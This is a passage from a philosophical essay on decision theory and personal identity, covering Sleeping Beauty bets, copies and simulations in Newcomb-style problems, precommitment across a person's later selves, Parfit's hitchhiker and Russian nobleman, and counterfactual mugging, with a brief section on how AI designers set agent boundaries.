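Because the rooms are dark, a conflict between two people becomes uncertainty that both share, and this leads to the averaging rule. But Stagio's uncertainty never exists if the lights are on, so someone who prefers to protect the worse-off successor can ask why it should guide the choice. The argument is also less useful for comparing different numbers of successors, because a successor who wakes in the dark may be unsure which room he is in but knows that he was made.

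Greaves (2003), in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, reaches a similar kind of calculation without any uncertainty. She is discussing the many-worlds interpretation, but she notes that her argument against uncertainty applies equally to a divided brain. A chooser who knows that one successor will see one result and another successor will see a different one has no further fact to wonder about. Greaves proposes that the numbers in the expected utility formula can measure how much the chooser cares about each successor:

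V(a) = Σᵢ cᵢ uᵢ(a)

Here uᵢ(a) is how well successor i does if the chooser performs act a, and cᵢ is how much the chooser cares about that successor. The cᵢ add up to 1, as probabilities do, and philosophers call the set of them a *caring measure*.

Greaves imagines deciding whether to sign a form before an experiment with two results. If she signs, one successor will get chocolate and the other will be force-fed olives, which she hates. If she does not sign, neither will get anything. Suppose chocolate is worth 1, nothing 0 and olives −1. The value of signing is then how much she cares about the successor who gets chocolate minus how much she cares about the one who gets olives, so she should sign if she cares more about the first. She accepts that reasoning from what her successors would choose in ignorance can give the right answer, but thinks it hides the real reason, which is that she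 cares about them now.

For quantum branching, Greaves thinks the degrees of care should match the weights that physics assigns to the branches. She rejects equal care for each branch because the number of branches is not well defined. Slightly different ways of dividing reality into worlds give very different counts. Khawaja defends a form of branch counting against this charge in *Conquering Mount Everett*. Greaves's objection does not apply to Pre, because she will have exactly two successors, and physics gives her no weights to use instead of equal ones.

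The caring measure treats Pre's choice much as Price treated the man choosing an outing for a group of children. Her table can be complete even if it doesn't identify any person as her. This may not satisfy someone who insists on a selfish answer. Lefty and Righty can each look back and call Pre "me", but Pre cannot look forward and pick out one of them as uniquely "me", or give each a probability of being that person. On this sceptical view, she can still choose selfishly if one option is better for every successor, but there is no selfish answer if their interests conflict, as they do between A and B.

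The sceptic is right that identity does not settle how to choose. But a person can care about herself in the way Parfit describes and also give each of her successors a definite weight. Her decision problem then has an answer, though without those weights it is underspecified.

### Sleeping Beauty's ticket

Pre makes one choice on behalf of two later people. In other cases, two copies face the same choice and neither can tell which copy they are, or one person faces the same choice at two times and can't tell which time it is. The best-known example is the Sleeping Beauty problem.

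On Sunday, experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, make her forget it, and wake her again on Tuesday. Every awakening seems the same to her. When she wakes, how likely should she think it is that the coin landed heads? *Halfers* answer 1/2, because she always knew she would wake up and has learned nothing new. *Thirders* answer 1/3, because if the experimenters repeated the procedure every week, about a third of her awakenings would follow heads.

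Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, asks instead what Beauty should do. ("Anthropic" reasoning takes account of the fact that the reasoner exists to do it.) Each time she wakes, someone offers her a ticket that pays £1 if the coin landed tails, and she has to decide the most she should pay for it. Armstrong argues that this problem is often underspecified, because the answer depends on how she values the results of her different awakenings.

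Suppose the price is x and she always makes the same choice. After heads she loses x once. After tails she gains 1 − x twice. If she adds up the gains, buying is worth

½ × 2(1 − x) + ½ × (−x) = 1 − 3x/2

so she should pay anything up to £2/3. If she averages over awakenings, buying is worth

½ × (1 − x) + ½ × (−x) = ½ − x

and she should pay no more than £1/2. At a price of 60p, adding makes the ticket worth 10p more than it costs, while averaging makes it worth 10p less.

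If all the winnings go into one bank account that Beauty can use on Wednesday, she has good reason to add them, because tails will leave her with two profits. Averaging is more natural in a version called the *incubator*, where Beauty does not exist on Sunday. A machine creates one person after heads and two people in identical rooms after tails, and each person keeps her own winnings.

We cannot infer what Beauty believes about the coin from the price she will pay for a ticket. A thirder who follows causal decision theory (CDT) thinks tails has a probability of 2/3 and considers only the ticket in front of her, so she will pay up to £2/3. A halfer who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) thinks tails has a probability of 1/2, but treats her purchase as evidence that she also buys on the other day. She therefore counts the profit after tails twice, and will also pay up to £2/3. Conitzer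 (2019), in *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence*, reports a proof by Briggs that both combinations avoid a guaranteed loss in a certain class of cases. He has also shown that following EDT leads to such a loss in a slightly wider class.

Averaging has a complication of its own, because the result depends on whom Beauty includes. If she averages over the people in the experiment and n others who are unaffected by the bet, her highest price is

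(2 + 2n) / (4 + 3n)

This is £0.50 when n is 0, about £0.64 when n is 8, and almost £2/3 when n is very large, so someone who averages over a whole city will bet almost exactly like someone who adds.

### What does a selfish copy want?

Armstrong finds selfishness harder to define than altruism. Even a selfish person values some later versions of herself, or she could hardly count as making decisions. But there are different places to draw the line between those versions and other people.

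Armstrong calls the two people the incubator might create Beauty and Snow White. If the coin lands heads, the incubator creates one of them, with equal probability for each. If it lands tails, the incubator creates both. He considers two kinds of selfish Beauty, neither of whom cares about Snow White's money when Beauty and Snow White both exist. A *psychologically selfish* Beauty does care about a world where only Snow White exists, because Snow White is then the only person with her mind, but a *physically selfish* Beauty does not.

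| | Probability | Value of buying if physically selfish | Value of buying if psychologically selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Beauty exists | 1/4 | −x | −x |
| Heads, only Snow White exists | 1/4 | 0 | −x |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 1 − x | 1 − x |

For the physically selfish Beauty, the expected value of buying is ½ − 3x/4, so she should pay up to £2/3. For the psychologically selfish Beauty, it is ½ − x, so she should pay up to £1/2. They disagree only about the second row. The price in this case therefore depends on identity across possible worlds, specifically whether the one person created after heads would have been the Beauty who is now deciding, whichever body that person had.

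Armstrong thinks we should start with what an agent cares about and work out a useful concept of identity from that, so agents with different preferences may end up with different concepts. He also suspects that selfishness is unstable, because agents who can change their definition of it will have a motive to do so. If he is right, we cannot use a theory of identity to work out what Beauty should pay until she has settled what she cares about.

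These calculations assume that both copies will make the same choice and can reason on that basis. Armstrong admits that a causal decision theorist might object, because neither copy's choice causes the other's. *Anthropic decision theory*, his version of updateless choice for such cases, extends the assumption to agents who are not exact copies. It relies on *self-confirming linkings*, which are beliefs about how two agents' decisions are related, and which come true if both agents hold them. "We will both buy at this price" is an example if believing it gives each agent a reason to buy. An agent following the theory accepts such a linking with anyone who would do the same, and then maximises expected utility using the ordinary probabilities of the possible worlds.

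### The chooser who may be a simulation

Neal's argument for one-boxing under CDT also relies on uncertainty about which copy one is, since the chooser in Newcomb's problem may be the predictor's simulation. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, put numbers on this idea, giving each possibility a probability of 1/2. A simulated choice of one box adds $1,000,000 and a real one gives up $1,000, so one-boxing is better by

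0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $499,500

As in Neal's version, this assumes that the simulated copy wants money for the real participant. Carlsmith (2021) calculates in *Can you control the past?* that if the copy and the participant each want money only for themselves, two-boxing is better by $500 on average.

One could object that the copy *should* care about the real participant, because they share memories and plans. Carlsmith replies that the copy can consistently care only about itself, and that decision theorists don't normally tell people what to want. He also doubts that every good predictor needs a simulation, because a predictor might instead study people's genes or observe many similar people.

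Cooper and colleagues try to extend the argument to less accurate predictors. Suppose a predictor tosses a coin. After heads she fills the opaque box at random, and after tails she simulates the participant and fills the box according to the simulation's choice, so she is right 75% of the time. This has the structure of Sleeping Beauty, since someone makes the choice once after heads and twice after tails. A thirder assigns a probability of 1/3 to being the simulation, and a halfer assigns 1/4. Under CDT, both should one-box, which is better by about $332,667 for the thirder and $249,250 for the halfer.

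The paper proves that, in a wide range of such problems, causal decision theory permits the policy that would have looked best in advance if the agent has suitable beliefs about which copy it is. The method fails in some cases where a tiny change in how the agent chooses causes a sudden jump in how the predictor or another agent behaves.

Some of the beliefs it requires are strange. In one example, a prisoner, Dorothea, has a twin who reasons much as she does and has to make the same choice twice. To reach the desired result, Dorothea assigns a probability of 1/7 to being herself and 6/7 to being a simulation that her twin is running. She still chooses whatever would be best for Dorothea, because the model gives the agent and all its simulations the same utilities. The model therefore assumes an answer to the question of whose gains a simulation wants.

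Carlsmith's main argument against CDT uses copies that do not share their money. A computer program wants money only for itself. Someone makes an exact copy, moves it far away, and gives both programs the same inputs. Each can either send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000. Because the programs are deterministic, they are certain to make the same choice, so each ends up with $1,000,000 if they send and $1,000 if they take. CDT recommends taking the $1,000, since sending the million has no effect on what the other does. The advice is the same if the program doesn't know which copy it is, because each copy cares only about itself and would gain $1,000 by taking the money.

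Carlsmith thinks it would be crazy to take the $1,000. Whether or not he is right, the case shows that two programs can make the same decision without having the same interests. A program can send the million because its copy will send a million back, without counting the copy's money as its own.

### Where a designer draws the line

People have to discover or decide which later selves and copies to care about, but the designer of a computer program can build in an answer. Conitzer argues that designers of AI systems have to decide where one agent ends and another begins, which economists and AI researchers usually take as given.

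His example is a fleet of self-driving cars of the same make. They all receive the same software updates, which may use data recorded by any of them, so in some ways they form one large system. But an owner may think of her car as having its own AI, and expect it to put her safety first and keep her location private. The boundary can depend on the purpose. A car might favour its own passengers but share all its data, or treat everyone's safety equally and share very little.

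The designer also chooses what a program remembers. Conitzer suggests that if a program's memory is erased whenever it starts to serve a new user, we may think of it as several agents. Such a program could face Beauty's choice if, for example, it runs once after heads and twice after tails, and each run may buy the £1 ticket. If both runs serve one customer with one account, that customer profits twice after tails, and the program should pay up to £2/3. If each run serves a different customer, the designer has to decide whether to add the customers' gains, average them, or build each run to count only its own customer's gains. In the last case, the designer must also decide whether a run should give any weight to a world where it serves nobody.

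Conitzer also imagines two cars of the same make passing each other in a kind of Prisoner's Dilemma, where driving aggressively corresponds to defecting and driving defensively to cooperating. Since both cars run the same algorithm, a designer who chooses "defensive" chooses it for both. Even a causal decision theorist can recommend this choice, because it causes both cars to drive defensively.

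## Binding a later self in advance

Exact copies of a program make the same choice when they receive the same inputs, but successive stages of one person often choose differently, even when everything has happened as the earlier stage expected. Someone who foresees this may use *precommitment*, acting now to limit or change what she will do later. We can describe this as one agent controlling herself or as one self restraining another.

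Suppose Irene can have 10 units of enjoyment on day 1 or 15 on day 2. She is *present-biased*, meaning she gives extra weight to immediate enjoyment. She values any later enjoyment at half as much, whether it is one day away or two.

| | 10 on day 1 | 15 on day 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value to Irene on day 0 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Value to Irene on day 1 | 10 | 7.5 |

On day 0 Irene prefers to wait for the 15, but on day 1 she prefers the 10. On day 0 she should therefore be willing to give up as much as 7.5 − 5 = 2.5 units of that day's enjoyment to have a friend lock the smaller reward away. On day 1 she would give up just as much to have it unlocked.

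The lock is worth 2.5 on day 0 whether or not the woman who wakes on day 1 is the same person, because the calculation uses only how much Irene cares on day 0 about each later day. But identity affects how we should judge her choice. If one woman lives through all three days, she gives up 10 to gain 15. If a different woman lives each day, the first takes 10 from the second so that the third can have 15, and we would normally ask what entitles her to do that.

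### Three ways to deal with a change of mind

The economist Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, worked out when such reversals occur. Someone may look forward to champagne on 26 September because it is their birthday, or care about it more as the day approaches. Only the second kind of concern causes trouble, because the distance to a date shrinks while the date stays the same. Let λ(d) be the weight a person gives to something d days away. A person who keeps reconsidering will always confirm her earlier plans if and only if

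λ(d) = kᵈ

for some constant k. Such weights fall by the same proportion each day, like those that would have stopped Clara from paying to switch rewards and then to switch back. Irene's weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.5. On day 0 she therefore counts days 1 and 2 equally, but on day 1 she counts the nearer day double.

Strotz describes three kinds of people whose weights do not fit the formula. The survey *Who Are I* (He and Zhou, 2021) gives the modern names for two of them.

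- The *naive* chooser, whom Strotz calls a spendthrift, does not foresee the change. Irene would plan to wait and then take the 10.
- The *precommitter* foresees the change and prevents it. Irene would pay for the lock.
- The *sophisticated* chooser foresees the change but cannot prevent it. She picks the best plan among those that her later selves will actually carry out.

Precommitment is common. Strotz mentions savings clubs with poor returns, and he took his own salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, giving up interest he could have used. He suggests that the strongest device available to most people may be joining the army or getting married. He thinks uncertainty about their future wants and opportunities keeps people from binding themselves more often. If Irene thought there was a 40% chance that the 15 would never arrive, waiting would be worth only 0.6 × 7.5 = 4.5 to her on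 day 0. That is less than the 5 she gets from the earlier reward, so she should refuse the lock even if it were free.

### A game among selves

A sophisticated chooser treats her later selves as players in a game. A strategy û, which says what to do at each time t and in each situation x, is an *intra-personal equilibrium* if no self would gain by departing from it alone:

û(t,x) = the act a that maximises J(t, x; a now, û afterwards)

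Here J measures how good the whole course of action looks to the self at time t. (If several acts are equally good, û may specify any of them.) "Wait on day 1" cannot be part of an equilibrium for Irene, because her day-1 self would gain 2.5 by taking the 10.

He and Zhou explain that this definition fails in continuous time, since what a self does at a single instant has no effect on the outcome. The usual fix is to let each self control a short interval. A strategy is then an equilibrium if, as the interval shrinks towards zero, no self can gain at a positive rate by departing from it.

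Foresight does not always help. Suppose Irene can also take 6 on day 0 and get nothing later. If she is naive, she expects to wait for the 15, which is worth 7.5 to her, so she turns down the 6. On day 1 she gives in and takes the 10. If she is sophisticated, she knows that she would take the 10 on day 1, which is worth only 5 to her on day 0, so she takes the 6. He and Zhou report a similar result by the economists O'Donoghue and Rabin, in which sophisticated choosers act too early and do worse in the long run than naive ones.

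Whether the naive Irene does better depends on who is judging. She gets 10 instead of 6, but on day 0 she values 10 tomorrow at only 5, so by that day's standards the sophisticated Irene chose well. He and Zhou conclude that no uniform standard ranks the three types. Still, every self would prefer the 15 to the 6, since the 15 is worth 7.5 to her on days 0 and 1, and 15 on day 2. The sophisticated Irene predicts correctly and makes the best choice open to her each day, yet she ends up with the 6, which all her selves like less than the 15 they could have had.

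### Which Irene is in charge?

Strotz writes that a man who abandons yesterday's plan does so because "to-day he is a different person" with new weights. He compares a lifetime to a family of brothers who share the income from an estate. The eldest controls the money, and everyone knows that each year the eldest will die and the next brother will take over. The eldest might set up an irrevocable trust, or favour the brothers he likes while he is in charge. Strotz concludes that it makes no sense to ask what "the consumer" wants, because "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals".

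In practice, he suggests trusting a person's judgement about how to divide things between future dates, as long as none of those dates is close. This favours the Irene of day 0 over the Irene of day 1 in the original choice, but only because day 0 is further from the temptation. The Irene of day 1 is no less Irene, and a stranger with equally good information would be just as far from the temptation as the Irene of day 0.

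Another way to resolve the conflict is to add a third party. *Allocation among multiple selves* (Liu, Friedman and Weidenholzer, 2025) models a person as an impulsive self called Hot, another self called Cold, and a central Ego that divides the available resources between them and cares only about how well they do. For standard preferences, neither Hot nor Cold gets the combination of goods it most wants, and each chooses a more extreme combination than it would if it controlled everything. The model predicts what happens when Ego is in charge, but it assumes Ego's authority.

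### The hitchhiker's promise

Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* describes a man whose earlier and later selves disagree about a debt, as Irene's disagree about a reward. His car breaks down in the desert at midnight, and the only other driver is a stranger. The man offers a large reward for a lift home, which he can pay only when he gets there. He cannot lie convincingly, and he never does what he believes will be worse for him. He knows that once he is home he will gain nothing by paying, so he cannot sincerely promise to pay, and the stranger leaves him there.

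Yudkowsky and Soares use a version in which the traveller will die if the driver leaves her. Being left costs her the equivalent of $1,000,000, the driver wants $1,000 on arrival, and the driver can detect lies with 99% accuracy. If the driver is equally accurate about honest promises, the figures are as follows:

| The traveller promises to pay, and | Chance of a lift | Result with a lift | Result without a lift | Expected result |
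|---|---|---|---|---|
| she would pay on arrival | 99% | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 | −$10,990 |
| she would not pay on arrival | 1% | $0 | −$1,000,000 | −$990,000 |

In the desert, followers of every decision theory would sign a contract that forced them to pay. Without one, they disagree about what to do in the city. Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends keeping the money, because paying can no longer affect the rescue. Evidential decision theory (EDT) also recommends keeping it, because the traveller already knows she is safe. Functional decision theory (FDT) recommends paying, because the driver's judgement depended on what the traveller's decision procedure would do in the city.

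Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it should also be rational to behave predictably as if one were already bound. They think using a correct theory should be rational by that theory's own standards, whereas by CDT's standards, its followers should stop using it in future problems of this kind. They report that some causal decision theorists, including Joyce, accept that a rational person can be inconsistent over time.

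Parfit gives a reason not to infer that an act is rational from the fact that it was rational to bind oneself to it. The self-interest theory implies that keeping a promise is irrational when doing so would be worse for us. Under that theory, it might still be rational to acquire the belief that keeping such a promise is rational, perhaps with a hypnotist's help, because people who believe this get lifts. But if the theory is true, the belief is false, and if the theory is false, its recommendation gives the belief no support.

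He illustrates the point with a robber who threatens to shoot a man's children unless the man opens a safe. The man takes a drug that makes him crazy for a while, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, but what he does under its influence is not. A defender of paying therefore needs a separate argument that acts are rational when they result from a rational disposition.

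Everyone in the dispute agrees that the woman in the city is the woman from the desert, so that fact alone cannot make her promise binding. But it does explain why the rescue counts as a gain for the person who pays. Suppose instead that the traveller says her sister in the city will pay, and the driver can judge over the telephone whether this is true. If the sister cares only about her own money, even FDT advises her to refuse, because being disposed to pay would cost her $1,000 and save a life that her payoffs don't include.

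### The Russian nobleman

In the desert, both the earlier and the later self would rather have the rescue and the debt than neither. *Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973) describes a case with no such common ground. A young Russian socialist will inherit large estates in several years. He means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he has ceased to exist and regard the man who asks as only his later self. In middle age he does ask her, which raises the question of whether she should refuse.

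We normally think that someone to whom we have made a promise can release us from it. We make exceptions when something clouds their judgement, as with a smoker who begs for the cigarettes he asked a friend to withhold, or Odysseus tied to the mast while the Sirens sing. But Parfit supposes that the middle-aged nobleman is thinking clearly. In *Reasons and Persons* he adds the case of a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to ignore any later order to the contrary. If the general then orders a retreat, the troops should retreat. Similarly, if the nobleman is one person throughout, his latest request should prevail, even though he told his wife to ignore it.

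The wife can consider herself still bound by her promise if she thinks the man she made it to no longer exists. She loved the young man, and she may feel that his cynical successor can no more release her than a stranger could. Parfit finds this way of thinking natural when the psychological connections between the two men are weak. He admits that people could talk of "a new self" just to escape their obligations, but he points out that such talk can also express a sincere belief, and that the wife does not choose what she believes.

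Dividing the nobleman into two selves strengthens his wife's duty to the younger one, but it weakens the younger one's claim to dispose of land that he will not own for several years. If the man who inherits is somebody else, the young socialist has given away another man's estate. Parfit notes that a promise like "I and all my later selves shall help you" is open to the objection that I can bind only my present self. The wife has grown older too, so if weak connections can release people from their promises, as Parfit thinks plausible, she may no longer be bound by a promise her younger self made. *Parfit and the Russians* (1989) argues that the case is more complicated than Parfit allows and that his view might be much harder to live with than he suggests.

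Personal identity can therefore support the claims of either the earlier or the later self, depending on the case. If Irene is one person over time, her earlier self seems to have some right to restrain her later self, since both the loss and the gain will be hers. In the nobleman's case, the same assumption gives his later self the right to undo what he arranged earlier.

### Can a plan bind without a lock?

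Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, gives the kind of argument a defender of paying needs. A farmer's crops will be ready next week and her neighbour's a week later. Both would do better by harvesting together, but the neighbour will help only if she sincerely assures him that she will help in return. She is about to retire to Florida and does not care about him, so when his turn comes she will have nothing to gain by helping. If she judges each act only by what follows it, she knows that she will not help, so she cannot sincerely assure him that she will, and she harvests alone.

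Gauthier thinks she should compare whole courses of action instead. She can choose to give a sincere assurance and keep it, but she cannot give one while planning to break it, because nobody can sincerely promise what they intend not to do. She might still change her mind later. Keeping her word is part of the best course she can choose, and Gauthier holds that this gives her a sufficient reason to help when the time comes.

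Someone who agrees with Parfit will answer that this belief may be useful to her but is still false. Gauthier replies that the comparison with belief is misleading. A belief has to match a truth that does not depend on how anyone reasons, but he denies that acts have to meet a comparable standard. In his view, a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes one's life go best, counting the acts it makes possible as well as those it recommends, and an act is rational if such a way of deliberating supports it.

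Gauthier's 1994 theory applies only when keeping a commitment leaves the person better off than if they had never made it. A threat that fails does not usually meet this condition, because carrying it out makes things worse for everyone. MacIntosh (2022) notes that Gauthier's 1984 theory counted carrying out certain threats as rational, whereas the 1994 theory covers only assurances.

These ideas developed from Gauthier's *constrained maximisation*. McClennen (2009) summarises it in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* as the view that, under certain conditions, it is rational to be disposed to follow a fair cooperative scheme instead of always maximising one's own utility. McClennen's own theory of *resolute choice* similarly holds that a rational agent carries out a plan she did well to adopt, even if she would now prefer something else.

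The hardest test for both theories is a puzzle by Gregory Kavka. A billionaire will pay someone $1,000,000 if, at midnight, they intend to drink a toxin the next day that will make them ill for a day. The money will arrive before the time to drink, and they may keep it even if they don't drink. Gauthier and McClennen say that a rational person would form the intention and then drink. Gauthier points out that most people would agree to spend the night tied to a couch, with a tube ready to release the toxin into their mouth in the morning, if that were the only way to get the money. Deciding to drink the toxin achieves the same result with less discomfort.

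But in the morning there is no tube, and the person holding the glass has nothing to gain from drinking. She needs her own reason to drink, and the usefulness of last night's intention does not seem to be one. Gauthier can reply that she chose the whole course of action, and that drinking is the part that remains. This reply works only if she is the person who formed the intention. A successor who merely woke up with the intention never chose that course of action and has no obligation to complete it. So Gauthier's argument requires a persisting agent, but a persisting agent may not be enough. A critic can grant that she is the same person and still ask why last night's choice should outweigh everything she now cares about.

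Gauthier's argument works better for Irene when she has three rewards to choose from. If she turns down the 6 and sticks to her plan, on day 1 she still expects the 15, which is worth 7.5 to her that day. Without the plan she would have had only the 6, so the plan leaves her better off even by her standards on day 1. In the original case, which doesn't include the 6, she would have had 10 without a plan. Keeping to the plan therefore makes her worse off by her standards on day 1, and it passes Gauthier's test only if we use her values on day 0 or add up the enjoyment in her life. Gauthier concedes that, because people's perspectives change over time, acting successfully on their reasons will not always make their lives go as well as possible.

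The philosopher Michael Bratman explains the importance of plans differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), he holds that there is rational pressure to stick to a plan that has no problems, and that a planner should consider how she will see things at the end. An Irene who took the 10 will have nothing left on day 2 and will wish she had waited, so this test favors keeping to her plan. It does not obviously support drinking the toxin, since someone who is already rich would probably regret making herself ill for nothing. If each day's Irene is a separate agent, however, the Irene of day 2 is only complaining that she missed out, and the Irene who took the 10 can reply that her own interests counted too.

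In more recent work, Bratman suggests that the planner may be under pressure to change her present preference rather than act against it. Irene would then have her own reason to wait on day 1, because she would want to wait. The philosophers Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman doubt that resoluteness is so important. Someone who takes a break from writing a memo to surf the web has to stop in time to finish the memo, but they don't need to have planned when to stop. It is enough that they sometimes pass up what would be best at that moment.

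### A decision that takes time

Resolute choice connects separate decisions through a plan. Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, argue that what looks like a separate decision may be only the last part of a longer one. Their example is Newcomb's problem, where they recommend taking one box.

They compare the decision to a golf swing. The follow-through comes after the ball has left the club, so it cannot affect the ball's flight, but a swing that is going to stop short usually hits the ball badly. A golfer with a sore shoulder who plans to relax as soon as she has hit the ball, reasoning that it will already be on its way, will play one bad shot after another. They argue that a player's decision in Newcomb's problem similarly begins by the time the predictor interviews her, and that taking one box is the follow-through.

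The coherence of a rational person's beliefs, desires and choices over time unifies the process. The player's state of mind before the interview is a common cause of the prediction and her eventual choice. Viger and colleagues therefore reject the two-boxer's claim that someone who took one box and won $1,000,000 would have won $1,001,000 by taking both. To choose differently, she would have needed a different state of mind beforehand, and the predictor would almost certainly have noticed. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn had already placed the whole decision at the time of the interview, but Viger and colleagues prefer to call it a process because the player may change her mind several times afterwards.

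They grant that the argument would not apply to a substitute. If the player falls ill and a friend whom the predictor never studied takes her place, the friend should take both boxes. The argument requires psychological continuity between the person interviewed and the person who chooses. It does not require them to be the same person, because it would also apply to an exact duplicate of the player, whose choice the predictor could forecast equally well.

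A causal decision theorist can accept a common cause and still take both boxes, because a common cause gives the choice no influence over the money. Viger and colleagues answer that a committed one-boxer who switched at the last moment would be irrational, because she would be acting against her own psychological history. But consistency with one's history does not by itself favour one box, since a lifelong two-boxer is consistent when she takes both. The golf comparison is also weak. A golfer may be physically unable to make a good swing and then stop it cleanly, but a player who is still deliberating has to regard both choices as open. If they are open, the comparison does not show that taking the extra $1,000 would cost her anything.

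### Is it a fault to be exploitable?

Irene can be exploited in much the same way as Clara. Suppose her friend charges 2 for the lock on day 0 and 2 for the key on day 1, and Irene does not know that the key will be for sale. Each price is below the 2.5 she is willing to give up, so she buys both, paying 4 in total to end up with the 10 she could have had for free.

Hedden answers the Dutch book argument by saying that two selves can do badly together without either being irrational. That would excuse buying the key, but buying the lock was still a mistake if Irene could easily have found out about the key. Her mistake would be failing to predict what someone would do, just as it would be if she had paid to lock a neighbour's larder without checking whether the neighbour could buy a key.

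Other people can be exploited even though their preferences never change. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alex prefers computer A to B, B to C and C to A. He starts with C and $100, pays a dollar for each trade to a computer he prefers, and after three trades has C again and $97. Suppose instead that three different people with Alex's preferences make the trades, one after another. Each pays a dollar for a computer he likes better, and none is worse off by his own standards. The $3 loss therefore counts against a chooser only if one person pays all of it. But we can criticise Alex's preferences without appealing to the loss, because if he could choose among all three computers, he would prefer another to whichever he picked.

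Treating a person's stages as separate agents can also replace a charge of imprudence with a charge of harming others. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man wearing a device that passes an electric current through his body. Each week he can permanently turn it up one setting and receive $10,000. He never feels the difference between one setting and the next, but after a thousand steps he is in agony that he would not have accepted for any amount of money. He has been imprudent if he is one person, but if a different person turned the dial each week, nobody has harmed himself. The last man instead has a serious complaint against the others, who took the money and left him with the pain.

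The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets aside people so fragmented over time that they have no lasting concerns, because inconsistent choices may be unavoidable for them. This exclusion is sensible and does not depend on a theory of identity. The sophisticated Irene takes 6 although all her selves would rather have the 15. This result counts against the way she chooses if she has a lasting concern for how the three days go as a whole. If she has no such concern, her selves are like three strangers who would all benefit from an agreement but cannot enforce one.

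## Paying for the sake of an outcome that did not happen

When Irene waits on day 1, somebody enjoys the 15 units on day 2, whoever that is. In a stranger kind of sacrifice, the chooser gives something up for a reward that would have arrived only if a coin had landed the other way, so nobody who will ever exist benefits.

### The counterfactual coin toss

A stranger offers a player a game with one toss of a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, the stranger will ask her for $1. If it lands heads, the stranger will give her $2, but only if a very reliable predictor foresaw that she would have paid the $1 after tails. She agrees to play, and the coin lands tails.

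| | Heads | Tails | Expected value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay after tails | +$2 | −$1 | +$0.50 |
| Refuse after tails | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, being someone who pays has an expected value of 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50. Now that the coin has landed tails, paying costs her $1 and gains her nothing.

The problem is usually called *counterfactual mugging*, after Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), where the sums are $100 and $10,000 and paying has an expected value of $4,950 before the coin toss. Nesov's player learns of the game only after the coin has landed, so she could not precommit, and she will never play again. He also stipulates that the coin lands the same way in almost every branch of reality, so she cannot assume that a real successor collects the prize in another branch.

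The description is consistent whether the person pays or refuses. The forecast matters only if the coin lands heads, so someone the predictor expects to refuse can still see tails and refuse.

Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends refusing, because paying has no good effects. Evidential decision theory (EDT) also recommends refusing, because the player already knows the coin landed tails and paying would not be evidence of anything good. Updateless decision theory (UDT) recommends paying, because the policy of paying had the higher expected value before the toss. Versions of functional decision theory (FDT) that do not update on observations also recommend paying.

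One-boxers usually get a million dollars and Parfit's hitchhiker survives, but the player who pays after tails is a dollar poorer than she would have been without the game. Paying therefore fails Gauthier's test for keeping a commitment.

A reader of Nesov's post proposed a more familiar version. A company is selling the last two tickets in a lottery for $100 each, and one of them will win $10,000. You are away, so your neighbour buys one for you with his own money, and it loses. Most people would probably pay him back. But the neighbour has lost $100, and you will still live next door to him. It is also unclear whether he would have kept a winning ticket if he had thought you would not repay him for a losing one. The intuition that you should repay him is therefore weak evidence about the coin toss.

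### Alice, Bob and Clare

The essay *You're Not One "You"* replaces the player with three people. Alice accepts the game before the toss. Bob receives the $2 after heads if the predictor foresees that Clare would pay the $1 after tails. Alice cares equally about Bob and Clare, who each care only about themselves.

| | Clare would pay | Clare would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Alice, before the toss | +$0.50 | $0 |
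| Bob, after heads | +$2 | $0 |
| Clare, after tails | −$1 | $0 |

Alice and Bob want Clare to pay. Clare would rather not, and hardly anyone would call her irrational. The essay argues that the single player's position is the same, except that her three "selves" are much more alike and have closer causal ties. Suppose each self wants as much money as possible for the people she might still become. Before the toss, those people include a winner and a loser, but after tails they include only people who saw tails. The player can therefore reverse her preference while keeping the same kind of aim.

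On this reading, it is not foolish to want to bind oneself beforehand and to want to escape afterwards. Alice would be sensible to make Clare sign a contract, as she would with anyone whose interests differed from her own.

What remains open is whose interests the player should serve after tails. We can put this as a weight. If Clare gives Bob's money a weight of w and her own a weight of 1 − w, paying is worth

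2w − (1 − w) = 3w − 1

so she should pay if w is above 1/3. Alice gives them equal weights, which makes paying worth $0.50. A Clare who counts only her own money has w = 0, which makes it worth −$1. The essay calls the choice of whom to prioritise a "free parameter", and neither the coin nor the predictor determines it.

Supporters of FDT often point out that its followers end up richer on average. The essay argues that this is circular. Payers average $0.50 by Alice's measure, but the dispute is about whether Clare should use that measure. By Clare's own measure, refusers do a dollar better, but it is equally circular for a defender of EDT to cite this. The author suspects that there is no objective answer, because decision theory tells agents how to pursue their goals, not whether they should share the same goals.

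The circularity objection is sound, but the comparison with three people leaves out the fact that the player agreed to the game and Clare did not. If the woman who sees tails is the woman who agreed, she may have a reason to keep her word that Clare lacks. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* similarly treats the reason for paying as something like cooperation with one's past self, separate from the considerations decision theory usually deals with. Identity over time would then matter, since an exact duplicate made after the toss would have agreed to nothing. This reason is missing from Nesov's version, where nobody agreed to anything.

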